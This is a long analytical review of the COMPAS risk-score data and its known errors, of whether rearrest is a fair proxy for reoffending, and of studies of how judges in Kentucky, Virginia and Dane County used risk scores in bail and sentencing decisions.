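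If people with high scores were more likely to be in custody, the filter removed more of them and narrowed the range of scores. A score usually ranks people less well when they are more alike, so the AUCs from this file may understate how well COMPAS ranks defendants in general.

The sheriff's race categories include Hispanic alongside black, white, Asian and Native American. Official US statistics classify Hispanic as an ethnicity, so a person can be both black and Hispanic. In this file each person has only one category, so nobody can tell how many "white" or "black" defendants are also Hispanic.

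ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the day of the assessment. The assessments took place between January 2013 and December 2014, so the recorded ages are about 15 to 39 months too high, though Barenstein gives the maximum error as two years. Someone who was 23 when assessed can appear in the file as a 26-year-old.

Other errors affect the arrest data. If ProPublica's estimated false-match rate of 3.75 per cent holds for the whole file, about 270 of the 7,214 people are matched to someone else's record. The file also omits charges outside Broward, so a person rearrested only in neighbouring Miami-Dade County counts as having no new arrest.

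Bao and colleagues also call the choice of threshold arbitrary, because even people in the top band of a risk tool may be unlikely to be arrested again. In Kentucky, only 26 per cent of people with the highest scores on the Public Safety Assessment had a new arrest. Rearrest rates in Broward are much higher, but the cut-off error makes a threshold of 5 look more natural than it is. People with a new arrest start to outnumber the others at a score of about 5 in ProPublica's file, but at almost 7 in the corrected file.

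### Inferring the role of age

In its regression, ProPublica grouped defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that these bands are too crude and that ProPublica may have attributed an effect of age to race.

Northpointe's guide presents the violence score as a weighted sum in which age and age at first arrest lower the score and every other input can only raise it. Rudin and colleagues therefore looked for the lowest raw score at each age. Someone with that score should have no earlier arrests and the least risky value for every other input, so the score should depend on age alone. If the guide's formula were exact, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line when plotted against age.

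The general score falls by 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, 0.033 between 33 and 50, and 0.021 after that. The violence score falls faster among the young, by 0.205 points per year up to about 22.

The method works even though many inputs are missing, but it assumes that for most ages, the data include someone with the least risky answer to every item. Rudin and colleagues could check this only for criminal history, because they had very few of the other inputs even after adding records from the county clerk.

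| Group of items | Items available | Score that uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| History of non-compliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |
| Vocational and educational problems | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |

Apart from the two ages, they had 4 of the 26 items behind the general score. A model trained on the public file is therefore quite different from COMPAS.

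The shape of the curve matters because black defendants in Broward were younger, with a median age at assessment of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. ProPublica's regression puts a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old in the same age band, though they are almost 0.8 points apart on the curve. If black defendants are also younger within each band, the coefficient on race will include part of the effect of age.

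To test this, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race barely improved the predictions; in the linear model for the general score, the typical error fell from 0.573 to 0.562 points. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

This is a good reason to doubt the size of ProPublica's 45 per cent figure, but it does not reduce the effect to zero. For two groups of equal size, an improvement of that amount corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.2 points, about the same as the effect of a four-year age difference among defendants under 33.

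Rudin and colleagues also reject the unequal error rates as evidence of bias. They argue that ProPublica must have considered age and criminal history fair inputs, because it controlled for both in its regression, yet it compared error rates without accounting for either. Their objection does not follow, since someone can accept age as an input and still object to how the errors are distributed. Their experiment with a simpler rule shows more persuasively that a large racial gap can arise without a secret formula. Predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under gives black defendants a false positive rate about 10 points higher than that of white defendants, roughly half the gap in COMPAS.

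They also list 17 people who had low violence scores despite long or serious criminal records. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, and a score of 1. They suspect that staff entered the wrong facts or left some out. The error could also be in the public file, where a false match would attach a stranger's criminal record to a person with a low score.

### Northpointe's response

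Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020, and Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Jackson and Mendoza called the formula in the guide a "clearly informal description" and said that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the real formula may be nonlinear in age. Northpointe did not confirm their curve, but it conceded that an outsider cannot rely on the published equation.

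Two of the company's technical objections have some merit. Rudin and colleagues had tested whether age still mattered after they subtracted the curve, but they left age at first arrest in every model, and because it is closely related to age, the test could have missed a remaining effect of age. They had also counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When they switched to arrests, the general score was somewhat more clearly linked to criminal history, which weakens their earlier finding that the score depends little on a person's record.

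Jackson and Mendoza also said that every agency using the tool has full access to the tool's variables and scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that this access does not help the defendant, who receives only a notice in Wisconsin that the method is proprietary.

### Which faults could change a ranking

We mostly have to infer from how the measures work whether a particular data error changes the ranking of debiasing methods or only the size of the measured gaps.

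The cut-off error should have little effect on a ranking by error-rate gaps if the risk labels are already fixed, because the error rates hardly change. But it can reverse a ranking by accuracy, as Barenstein's counts show. In the original file, labelling every white defendant low risk would be right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for COMPAS at a threshold of 5. In the corrected file, the figures are 70 and 69 per cent. The original file therefore favours methods that close a gap by labelling more people high risk over those that label fewer. A ranking by positive predictive value could change too.

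The error also creates what Fabris and colleagues call data leakage, in which an input reveals the outcome. A model given the assessment date can learn that everyone scored after 1 April 2014 has a new arrest. If only some of the methods compared use that date, those methods will look more accurate than they are.

How groups are defined can also change the ranking of debiasing methods. Friedler and colleagues found that recording race as "white" or "not white" made one method more accurate with one type of model, so moving Hispanic defendants between groups could plausibly matter too. The wrong ages would put some people in the wrong age group, which would affect comparisons such as those in *FairSplit*.

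The choice of 5 or 8 as the threshold changes the size of the gaps in COMPAS's own labels but does not affect methods that train new models on the recorded arrests. False matches, arrests after the case has closed and the narrowed range of scores would also mainly change the size of the gaps if they affect each racial group equally. If they don't, they could change the ranking of debiasing methods too. ProPublica gave its rate of false matches only for the sample as a whole, so the published figures do not show whether one group's records are less accurate than another's.

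## What rearrest records say about reoffending

ProPublica's file would record arrests, not offences, even if every error in it were corrected. An offence appears in the file only if the police learn of it, identify a suspect and make an arrest, and most offences never lead to an arrest. Occasionally police arrest someone who did nothing, so the file can also overstate reoffending. Missing offences matter most for fairness when a larger share is missing for one group than for another.

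### Equal offending, unequal records

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 400 in each group reoffend. Police arrest 300 of the reoffenders in group A but only 200 in group B. The recorded reoffending rates are 30 and 20 per cent, although the true rate is 40 per cent in both groups. A designer builds a model that labels 70 per cent of reoffenders high risk, whether or not police catch them, and adjusts it until the error rates calculated from the records are the same for both groups.

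| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded arrest | 700 | 800 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 210 | 240 |
| Of those labelled, reoffended without an arrest | 70 | 140 |
| False positive rate in the records | 210 / 700 = 30% | 240 / 800 = 30% |
| True false positive rate | 140 / 600 = 23% | 100 / 600 = 17% |
| Positive predictive value in the records | 210 / 420 = 50% | 140 / 380 = 37% |
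| True positive predictive value | 280 / 420 = 67% | 280 / 380 = 74% |

The recorded false negative rate is 30 per cent in both groups, so the model, like Tool 2 in the earlier example, has error-rate balance only in the records. It wrongly flags 140 people in group A and 100 in group B. Many of the high-risk labels that look like mistakes in group B are correct, because those people reoffended but the police never caught them. The records also distort Northpointe's preferred measure, making high-risk labels look more reliable for group A when they are actually more reliable for group B.

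### How often an offence leads to an arrest

In the example, police catch one group more readily. There is good evidence of this for drug and traffic offences, which police mostly find by looking for them. For violent crime, US police records suggest the opposite.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white. Police made an arrest in 56 per cent of the incidents with a white offender and 42 per cent of those with a black offender.

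Those figures leave out crimes that the police never heard about. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) added them using a national survey in which people report whether they have been victims of crime and whether the police knew. They estimated how likely the police were to hear of an incident, given its type, the injuries, the people involved and other details. They weighted each police record accordingly, so that an incident with a 50 per cent chance of reaching the police counts as two. About half of violent offences reached the police. Arrests followed 21 per cent of all offences by white offenders and 17 per cent of those by black offenders, but with standard errors of 7 and 5 points, that difference could easily be due to chance.

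| Share of incidents leading to arrest | Known to police (2021 study), white / black offenders | Including unreported crime (2023 study), white / black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% / 67% | not covered |
| Rape (2023: all sex offences) | 27% / 25% | 5% / 5% |
| Robbery | 36% / 19% | 17% / 9% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% / 44% | 34% / 25% |
| Simple assault | 57% / 43% | 22% / 18% |

Much of the racial gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults, and 89 per cent of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54 per cent, and 57 per cent of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police forces with more black offenders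 may make fewer arrests because they put less effort into crimes with black victims, or because residents who distrust the police cooperate less. The FBI data contain too little about investigations to tell which.

After adjusting for the details of each crime and for unreported crime, Fogliato and colleagues found a clear racial difference only for robbery, where the odds of arrest were 23 per cent higher for white offenders. Even these adjusted results are not robust. In the 2021 study, white assault offenders were relatively more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, whereas in the 2023 study this was true when the victim was black. Both papers warn that the estimated effect of race changes with the crimes included.

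It is therefore hard to argue that racial bias in arrests explains the higher rate of violent rearrest among black defendants in Broward. But Florida was not among the 16 states in the 2021 study, and the police data mostly count Hispanic offenders as white. The arrest rates are also per incident, whereas a rearrest record covers a person for two years. If each offence carries a separate 20 per cent chance of arrest, someone who commits five offences has a 67 per cent chance of being arrested at least once. Rearrest records are therefore more likely to miss occasional offenders than frequent ones, and they can miss a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another even if both groups have the same arrest rate per crime.

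COMPAS's general score also predicts any new misdemeanour or felony, including drug offences.

### Missed court dates

People often miss court because of work or transport rather than because they have fled. This matters because preventing flight is one of the few reasons US law accepts for detaining someone before trial. Bao and colleagues add that these problems are related to race and class. A tool trained on records of missed dates can therefore give a high "flight risk" to someone with an unpredictable job and no car. Detention is a poor response when a text reminder, free childcare at court or help with transport might be enough to get that person to court.

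Most datasets also record only whether a person ever missed a court date, not how many they attended. Someone who attends 95 per cent of hearings has about a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one if there are two, but about a 40 per cent chance if there are ten. A slow court that holds more hearings can therefore make the same person look much riskier. Bao and colleagues do not estimate how many missed dates involve flight, so the size of the error is unclear.

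### How much hidden reoffending would overturn a finding

Nobody knows how many reoffenders in Broward escape arrest, but one can calculate how many it would take to change a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They call people who reoffend without being arrested "hidden recidivists". For simplicity, they assume that there are no false arrests and that all hidden recidivists are white. The share of hidden recidivists among white defendants can also be read as how much that share exceeds the share among black defendants. For each possible share, they calculate the result if the hidden recidivists had the scores that would change it most.

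The finding that COMPAS is calibrated depends on there being few hidden recidivists, people who reoffended but were not rearrested, among the white defendants. In a regression test like the one Flores and colleagues used, COMPAS could fail if 4 per cent of white defendants were hidden recidivists, and would fail at 7 per cent whatever their scores. White defendants would then reoffend more often than black defendants with the same score. In a second test, which compares the groups at each score, 20 hidden recidivists, less than 1 per cent of the white defendants, would be enough if all of them had a score of 8. If they were spread more evenly across the scores, it would take 30.

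These are worst cases, and failing a significance test does not mean the miscalibration is large. But they show that rearrest records cannot establish calibration for reoffending without evidence about who reoffends without being arrested.

Fogliato and colleagues also examined whether the unequal error rates merely reflect unequal base rates. If black and white defendants in Broward really reoffended at the same rate, then about 12 per cent of white defendants, or 294 people, must have reoffended without being rearrested. The effect on ProPublica's figures depends on how COMPAS had classified them.

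| | White, as recorded | White, if all 294 were labelled low risk | White, if labelled like those with a new arrest | White, if all 294 were labelled high risk | Black, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 29% | 16% | 5% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 60% | 48% | 37% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 59% | 77% | 94% | 63% |

The error rates don't match in any of these cases. If COMPAS labelled hidden recidivists high-risk as often as other recidivists, the gap in false positive rates would grow from 21 to about 28 points, and high-risk labels would be much more reliable for white defendants. Someone who believes that the groups offend equally should therefore judge COMPAS to be less fair on both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's.

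This assumption is strong, though. It requires that a fifth of the white defendants with no new arrest did reoffend, and that no such black defendants did (or that the white share was higher by that much). The studies of violent crime don't support such a difference. It is more plausible for drug offences. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, although black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

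The same method can also show that a tool's apparent bias could come from the arrest records. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. (One passage says "underestimates", but undetected reoffending by white offenders could only explain an overestimate.) The error would disappear if 6.9 per cent of white recidivists had escaped arrest. Correcting the score to fit the arrest records would lower white offenders' scores and widen the racial gap, even though the original scores may have been accurate.

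### Outcomes that earlier decisions hide

Rearrest data also cover only the people whom judges release, although a risk tool scores everyone. This problem is known as selective labels. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied models adjusted to be fair on such a filtered sample. They call the disparity that remains in the full population "residual unfairness".

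In an imaginary example, groups A and B each have 600 people who would not reoffend if released. In each group, 300 of them have low scores, 200 medium and 100 high. Judges release all 600 in group A. Of the 600 in group B, they release only the 300 with low scores and 60 of those with medium scores.

| People who would not reoffend | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 | 360 |
| Threshold for a high-risk label | High scores only | Medium and high scores |
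| False positive rate among those released | 100 / 600 = 17% | 60 / 360 = 17% |
| False positive rate among everyone | 100 / 600 = 17% | 300 / 600 = 50% |

The harmless people whom judges released in group B look so safe that the designer chooses a lower threshold for that group. A single threshold for both groups would have been balanced in the full population. The method is meant to remove bias, but it carries the judges' harshness towards group B into the new tool.

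Kallus and Zhou prove that this pattern is general. If past decisions gave one group more benefit of the doubt, equalizing error rates on the resulting data tends to leave the other group worse off. This can happen even if those decisions favoured low-risk people in both groups, as long as they were sufficiently harsher on one.

They tested the idea on records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it targeted 11 per cent of innocent people in every racial group. When they estimated the rate for the city's whole population, it stayed at 11 per cent for non-Hispanic white residents but rose to 14 per cent for black residents, 15 per cent for black Hispanic residents and 20 per cent for white Hispanic residents.

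To get these figures, Kallus and Zhou gave more weight to stops of people whose race and precinct were under-represented in the police data. They also had to assume that, within each race and precinct, the people stopped were like everyone else in every other recorded characteristic. This is doubtful because those characteristics include the officer's reasons for suspicion. The size of the gaps depends on this assumption, though the proof does not.

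### Does a biased target make fairness cheap?

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) disputes the idea that fairness reduces accuracy, because arrests don't match offences. If rearrest is a biased measure of crime, a model that predicts rearrest less accurately might predict crime just as well, and a fairness constraint might even correct the bias. The paper supports this argument with new estimates from ProPublica's data.

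Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first estimate the effect of race by comparing black people with others who have similar recorded characteristics. Depending on the method, black people's risk scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher. They say they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables contains no measure of it, so the estimate probably partly reflects differences in people's records. They also treat the estimate as a sign of bias in arrest data, but they analysed COMPAS's own scores, which cannot show whether police arrest one group more readily.

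Next, they trained an ordinary model to imitate the COMPAS scores and found that it widened the racial gap. According to a footnote, black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to get a high-risk label in the original scores and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The paper reports this gap as a disparate impact ratio, which compares how often two groups get a given label and equals 1 if they get it equally often. The ratio fell from 0.48 in the scores to 0.38 in the predictions. The paper's definition of the ratio reverses the intended meaning. It divides the share of black people with a "positive" label by the share of others with one, and says that "positive" means high risk, which would mean that black people got high-risk labels about half as often as others.

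The increase is unsurprising, because a yes-or-no model gives each person the more likely label, which exaggerates differences between groups. If 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another are high risk, and the model's only input is group membership, it will label everyone in the first group high risk and nobody in the second. This would happen even if arrest records were perfect, so the increase does not show that COMPAS amplified bias in the data used to build it.

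The argument about cost depends on comparing the most accurate model with one that labels almost equal shares of each group high-risk (demographic parity). Cofone and Khern-am-nuai checked both against rearrest records, using data corrected for the two-year cut-off error.

| | Black defendants, ordinary → fair model | Others, ordinary → fair model |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 296 → 357 | 417 → 443 |
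| False positives | 107 → 250 | 124 → 171 |
| True negatives | 155 → 12 | 55 → 8 |
| False negatives | 63 → 2 | 27 → 1 |

If "positive" means high risk, as the article states, the fair model labels 607 of 621 black defendants and 614 of 623 others high risk. It achieves parity by giving nearly everyone the same label. It would be very odd to call this a correction of bias against black defendants, because 143 more of them are wrongly labelled high risk, and the false positive rate among those with no new arrest rises from 41 to 95 per cent.

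The stated convention also cannot be right, because it implies that 58 per cent of black defendants and 71 per cent of the others were rearrested, the reverse of the pattern in Broward. If "positive" instead means low risk, the rates are 42 and 29 per cent, close to those in the corrected file. The article's conclusion also uses this second convention, describing false negatives as low-risk people whom the model predicts to be high risk.

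On the second reading, the fair model labels nearly everyone low risk. Wrong high-risk labels fall from 90 to 3 across both groups, but of the 441 people with a new arrest, the model labels 421 low risk, up from 231. A court that followed it would release almost everybody, which may be a defensible policy but makes a risk tool pointless.

Bias in arrests does not justify the conclusion. A net 204 black defendants moved from high risk to low risk, and 143 of them had a new arrest. If police arrest black offenders more readily than white ones, the records miss a larger share of white offenders, but the 143 black defendants still reoffended unless their arrests were false. If any of the other 61 reoffended without being arrested, the new labels are even less accurate. For the fair model to be right about more than half of the 204, at least 42 of the 143 would have to be innocent of any new offence.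 Cofone and Khern-am-nuai mention false arrests but do not estimate how common they are.

A better argument against rearrest records is that they include minor offences, while courts care about violent crime. Many of the 143 may have been arrested for something that would not justify detention. But "Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" (2017) already used arrests for violent crime when it estimated how fairness constraints would affect public safety in Broward, and evidence of racial bias is weakest for that type of arrest.

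Their appendix contains more promising evidence. A second fair model, meant to equalize error rates, correctly labelled 461 of the 621 black defendants and 483 of the 623 others, compared with 463 and 489 under the ordinary model. Among people with no new arrest, the racial gap in wrong high-risk labels shrank from 17 points to 5. So the gap narrowed with almost no loss of accuracy, even when judged by rearrest. But 261 people with a new arrest got a low-risk label, up from 151. Whether the narrower gap justifies that increase depends on what those people did, which the tables do not show.

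Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also state their claim conditionally, saying that a fairness constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects for no more than the true bias in arrests. This version is more reasonable, but they never measure the true bias. Their nearest evidence is that their estimated race effect resembles an 11 per cent racial gap in pretrial detention found in another study. That gap concerns judges' decisions to hold people, not police decisions to arrest them.

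### When rearrest is good enough

Some researchers accept that arrest is a poor measure of drug crime but defend it as a measure of violent crime, for reasons that Fogliato and colleagues set out. The racial make-up of people arrested for violent crimes roughly matches the descriptions of offenders that victims give in surveys. Police are no more likely to arrest black violent offenders than white ones, and they have less discretion over serious crimes. Studies that asked prisoners and young offenders about their own crimes also found no racial disparity in arrests.

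This is a fairly strong case for using violent rearrest to compare black and white defendants as groups. It is a much weaker case for comparing people from different places or with different types of offence. A tool trained on records from both Memphis and Nashville would tend to underestimate the risk of people in Memphis. A tool that treats all violence alike would underestimate the risk of sex offenders, because so few of their crimes lead to arrest. Violent arrests are also rare, so there is less data to train a model on.

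Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote an argument by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel about two people with similar arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model would therefore improve its predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of crime. A designer who has to rely on arrest records may do better to leave out some inputs that predict arrest.

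To settle how far rearrest can be trusted, researchers would need to follow people after a risk assessment, ask them in confidence about new offences, and compare the answers with their arrest records. One long-running study, Pathways to Desistance, has collected such self-reports, but only from young offenders in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. People may also lie about their crimes, and a difference in honesty between groups would look just like a difference in arrests. Larger police datasets would not settle the question, because the FBI data cannot be used to follow a person from one incident to the next and contain only crimes that police know about. The public version of the victim survey contains little information about where crimes took place.

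For COMPAS, a study could estimate how much the share of defendants who reoffend without being arrested differs between white and black defendants. If that share is at least 7 percentage points higher among white defendants, the score is not calibrated for reoffending in Broward. If the difference is below about 4 points, the finding that the score is calibrated would probably still hold, unless the defendants who reoffended without being arrested were concentrated at a few scores.

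## What happens when judges receive risk scores

A risk score, however accurate, affects a defendant only when someone acts on it. In many courts, legislators or local officials first decide what each score should lead to, and a judge then follows the recommendation or departs from it. Benchmarks leave out both steps. Studies in four places have measured what judges did with scores, and only the last concerns COMPAS.

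| Place and decision | Tool | Comparison | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, bail | Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment | Before and after a 2011 law | Grew statewide, mostly because judges responded differently |
| Virginia, felony sentences | The state's own risk score | Before and after adoption | No clear change statewide; grew in the courts that used scores most |
| Dane County, Wisconsin, bail | Public Safety Assessment | Random assignment | Little change |
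| Broward County, Florida, sentences | COMPAS | Before and after adoption | Grew |

### From a score to a recommendation

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used a risk score simple enough to work out by hand. A court employee called a pretrial officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions about each arrested person and added up the points. For example, someone arrested with a case already pending (7 points), a missed court date (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, the highest score in the moderate band. An old felony conviction would have added one point and put that person in the high band (14 to 24). The officer then phoned a judge and reported the band but not the number, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

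Until June 2011, Kentucky did not tell judges how to use defendants' risk scores. House Bill 463 then recommended release without money bail for defendants in the low and moderate risk bands, and made no recommendation for those in the high band. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The low and moderate bands covered 90 per cent of cases, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 per cent. According to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the recommendation would have had to cover only scores below 4, instead of below 14, to match existing practice. The legislature was asking for far more lenience without changing how anyone's risk was calculated.

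The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Kentucky adopted in 2013, separates the two steps in the same way. It gives one six-point score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own table for turning scores into recommendations. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that local courts, prosecutors and public defenders agree on the table's entries. Two people with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in neighbouring counties.

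The label "high risk" can mean a 10 per cent chance of a new arrest on one instrument and a 42 per cent chance on another. A judge who thinks detention is justified only above 25 per cent should act on just the second label, but can't do so if the report leaves out the percentages.

### Kentucky: the same recommendation, different responses

Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, studied the 2011 law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. Judges set money bail less often after the law, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests before trial also rose. Judges who saw mostly white defendants became more lenient than others. Stevenson found no remaining effect of the law on racial disparities after allowing for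 different trends in different courts.

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) studied the same law using 383,080 initial bail decisions for men, made by 563 judges. Black defendants had higher risk levels on average, so some racial gap would have arisen even if every judge had followed the recommendation. But judges also overrode the recommendation more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level.

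Albright's 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects* measured the difference in a narrower set of 142,089 cases, all scored with the same version of the tool. It compared the change in the share of defendants who received lenient bail (release without money bail) in the low and moderate bands with the change in the high band, where the law recommended nothing. Before the law, about 30 per cent of each racial group received lenient bail. The recommendation raised that share by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants.

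If the recommendation alone had determined bail, black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. In practice they were 9.3 points less likely. A benchmark could have detected only the first gap. A debiasing method that removed it completely would still have left a gap of about 6 points if judges had kept departing from recommendations as before.

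A statewide racial gap can open even if every judge treats black and white defendants the same. Suppose two judges each grant lenient bail to 30 per cent of defendants of either race, and only the first responds to a new recommendation.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Lenient bail after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 800 | 200 | 50% |
| Second judge | 400 | 600 | 30% |
| **Both judges, share with lenient bail** | **520 / 1,200 = 43%** | **280 / 800 = 35%** | |

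Much of what happened in Kentucky resembles this example. When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the law, the extra racial gap shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. A judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker for each additional 10 points in the black share of the judge's caseload. That relationship is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so the cause might be the size of the place rather than the race of the defendants.

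It is less clear whether individual judges also treated the two groups differently. In the 2019 analysis, differences between judges explained most of the new gap among low-risk defendants, but a gap among moderate-risk defendants remained within the same judge's decisions. The two analyses cover different people and periods, and the later one combines low- and moderate-risk defendants, so their findings could both be true.

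### Why a recommendation changes decisions

Kentucky's judges already had access to risk levels before 2011, so a recommendation that only conveyed information should have changed very little. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation also changed who would take the blame. In *Who decides?*, an article for the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, McKay (2025) points out that a judge's mistakes are visible only when a released defendant commits a crime, because nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

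In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when:

chance of misconduct × cost of blame > chance that money bail leads to jail × cost of jailing someone

Suppose money bail leads to jail half the time, and the judge feels a burden of 1 unit for jailing someone and 5 units for being blamed for a bad release. Demanding money then carries an expected burden of 0.5, so the judge demands it from anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10 per cent. If a judge who followed the law can pass half the blame to the legislature, the burden of blame falls to 2.5 and the cut-off rises to 20 per cent, even though the judge's view of each defendant hasn't changed.

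The best evidence that the recommendation itself affects judges comes from people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so judges learned nothing new from the label, yet these defendants' rate of lenient bail also rose by about 15 points. This does not show that blame was the reason, since some judges may have thought they ought to do as the legislature asked.

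The size of the effect is also uncertain because the law made it compulsory to discuss risk levels, which judges had previously been free not to do. Albright estimates that judges were already using risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. The 2025 version of the paper therefore credits the recommendation with a 30 to 40 per cent increase in lenient bail near the cut-off, down from 50 per cent in the 2024 abstract. The racial comparison, which is not among the main sections of the 2025 version, did not include this correction.

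### Virginia: judges who disagree with the score

Virginia began using risk scores in felony sentencing in the early 2000s, hoping to send fewer low-risk people to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But the prison population did not fall as a result, and public safety did not detectably improve.

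Part of the reason is that judges considered more than the risk of rearrest. Young people are more likely to be arrested again, so youth raises the score. But many judges see youth as a reason for mercy, and Virginia's judges systematically gave young defendants lighter sentences than the score implied. A tool that relies heavily on age cannot improve decisions much if judges refuse to use age in that way. COMPAS also relies on age, so the same conflict could arise when judges use it at sentencing.

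Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 version found no statewide effect on racial disparities. But in the courts that appeared to use the scores most, black defendants' sentences rose relative to white defendants'. The statewide average may therefore reflect how little some courts used the scores more than what happens when judges follow them. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* also reports that Virginia's judges differed widely in how they used risk assessment and in whether they approved of it.

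Judges in both states could depart from the score, and in both they were more lenient towards white defendants than towards black defendants with the same score. This pattern could reflect bias, facts about the case that the score omits, or the differences between courts found in Kentucky.

### Dane County: a randomised trial

In a before-and-after study, some other change can look like the effect of a score. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by assigning cases effectively at random. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers. The assignment lasted 30 months, from 2017 to 2019. At a first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person on a promise to return.

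Imai and colleagues published the first results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which covered about 1,900 cases. Seeing the PSA made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were some signs that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, but it had little effect on racial differences. A trial of this size could easily miss a change of a few percentage points, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect on the racial gap than against a small one.

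Random assignment also gets round part of the problem of selective labels. Suppose 1,000 cases go to each arm of a trial, with these results:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature bond | 750 | 740 |
| Of these, stayed out of trouble | 600 | 595 |
| Of these, did not | 150 | 145 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature bond. But because people were assigned to the two arms at random, the total number who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in both. If five fewer of them got signature bonds when the judge saw the score, five more must have got cash bail. In this example, showing the judge the score prevents five mistaken releases and causes five mistaken demands for cash, so the judge is no more accurate than without it.

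*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the Dane County trial, found that the PSA's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. When the PSA and the judge disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher. In about a fifth of the cases decided without the PSA, the judge chose a signature bond where the PSA would have recommended cash bail. It also concluded that the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often on non-white defendants. These two conclusions are less certain than the finding about the judge's accuracy, because the PSA alone did not set bail for any group in the trial.

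In another bail system, by contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. This doesn't contradict the Dane County result, because the tools and courts differ and the first Dane County analysis covers only one judge, who may have been in the minority that overrides well.

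A trial can also change the behaviour it measures. A judge who sees the score in half of all cases may learn which facts matter and apply this to the other half, which would hide some of the score's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate several judges whose reactions depend on how the trial assigns cases, and shows that the trial's design can alter the measured effect on decisions. The simulation keeps the recorded outcomes fixed, so it cannot show what would have happened to the defendants.

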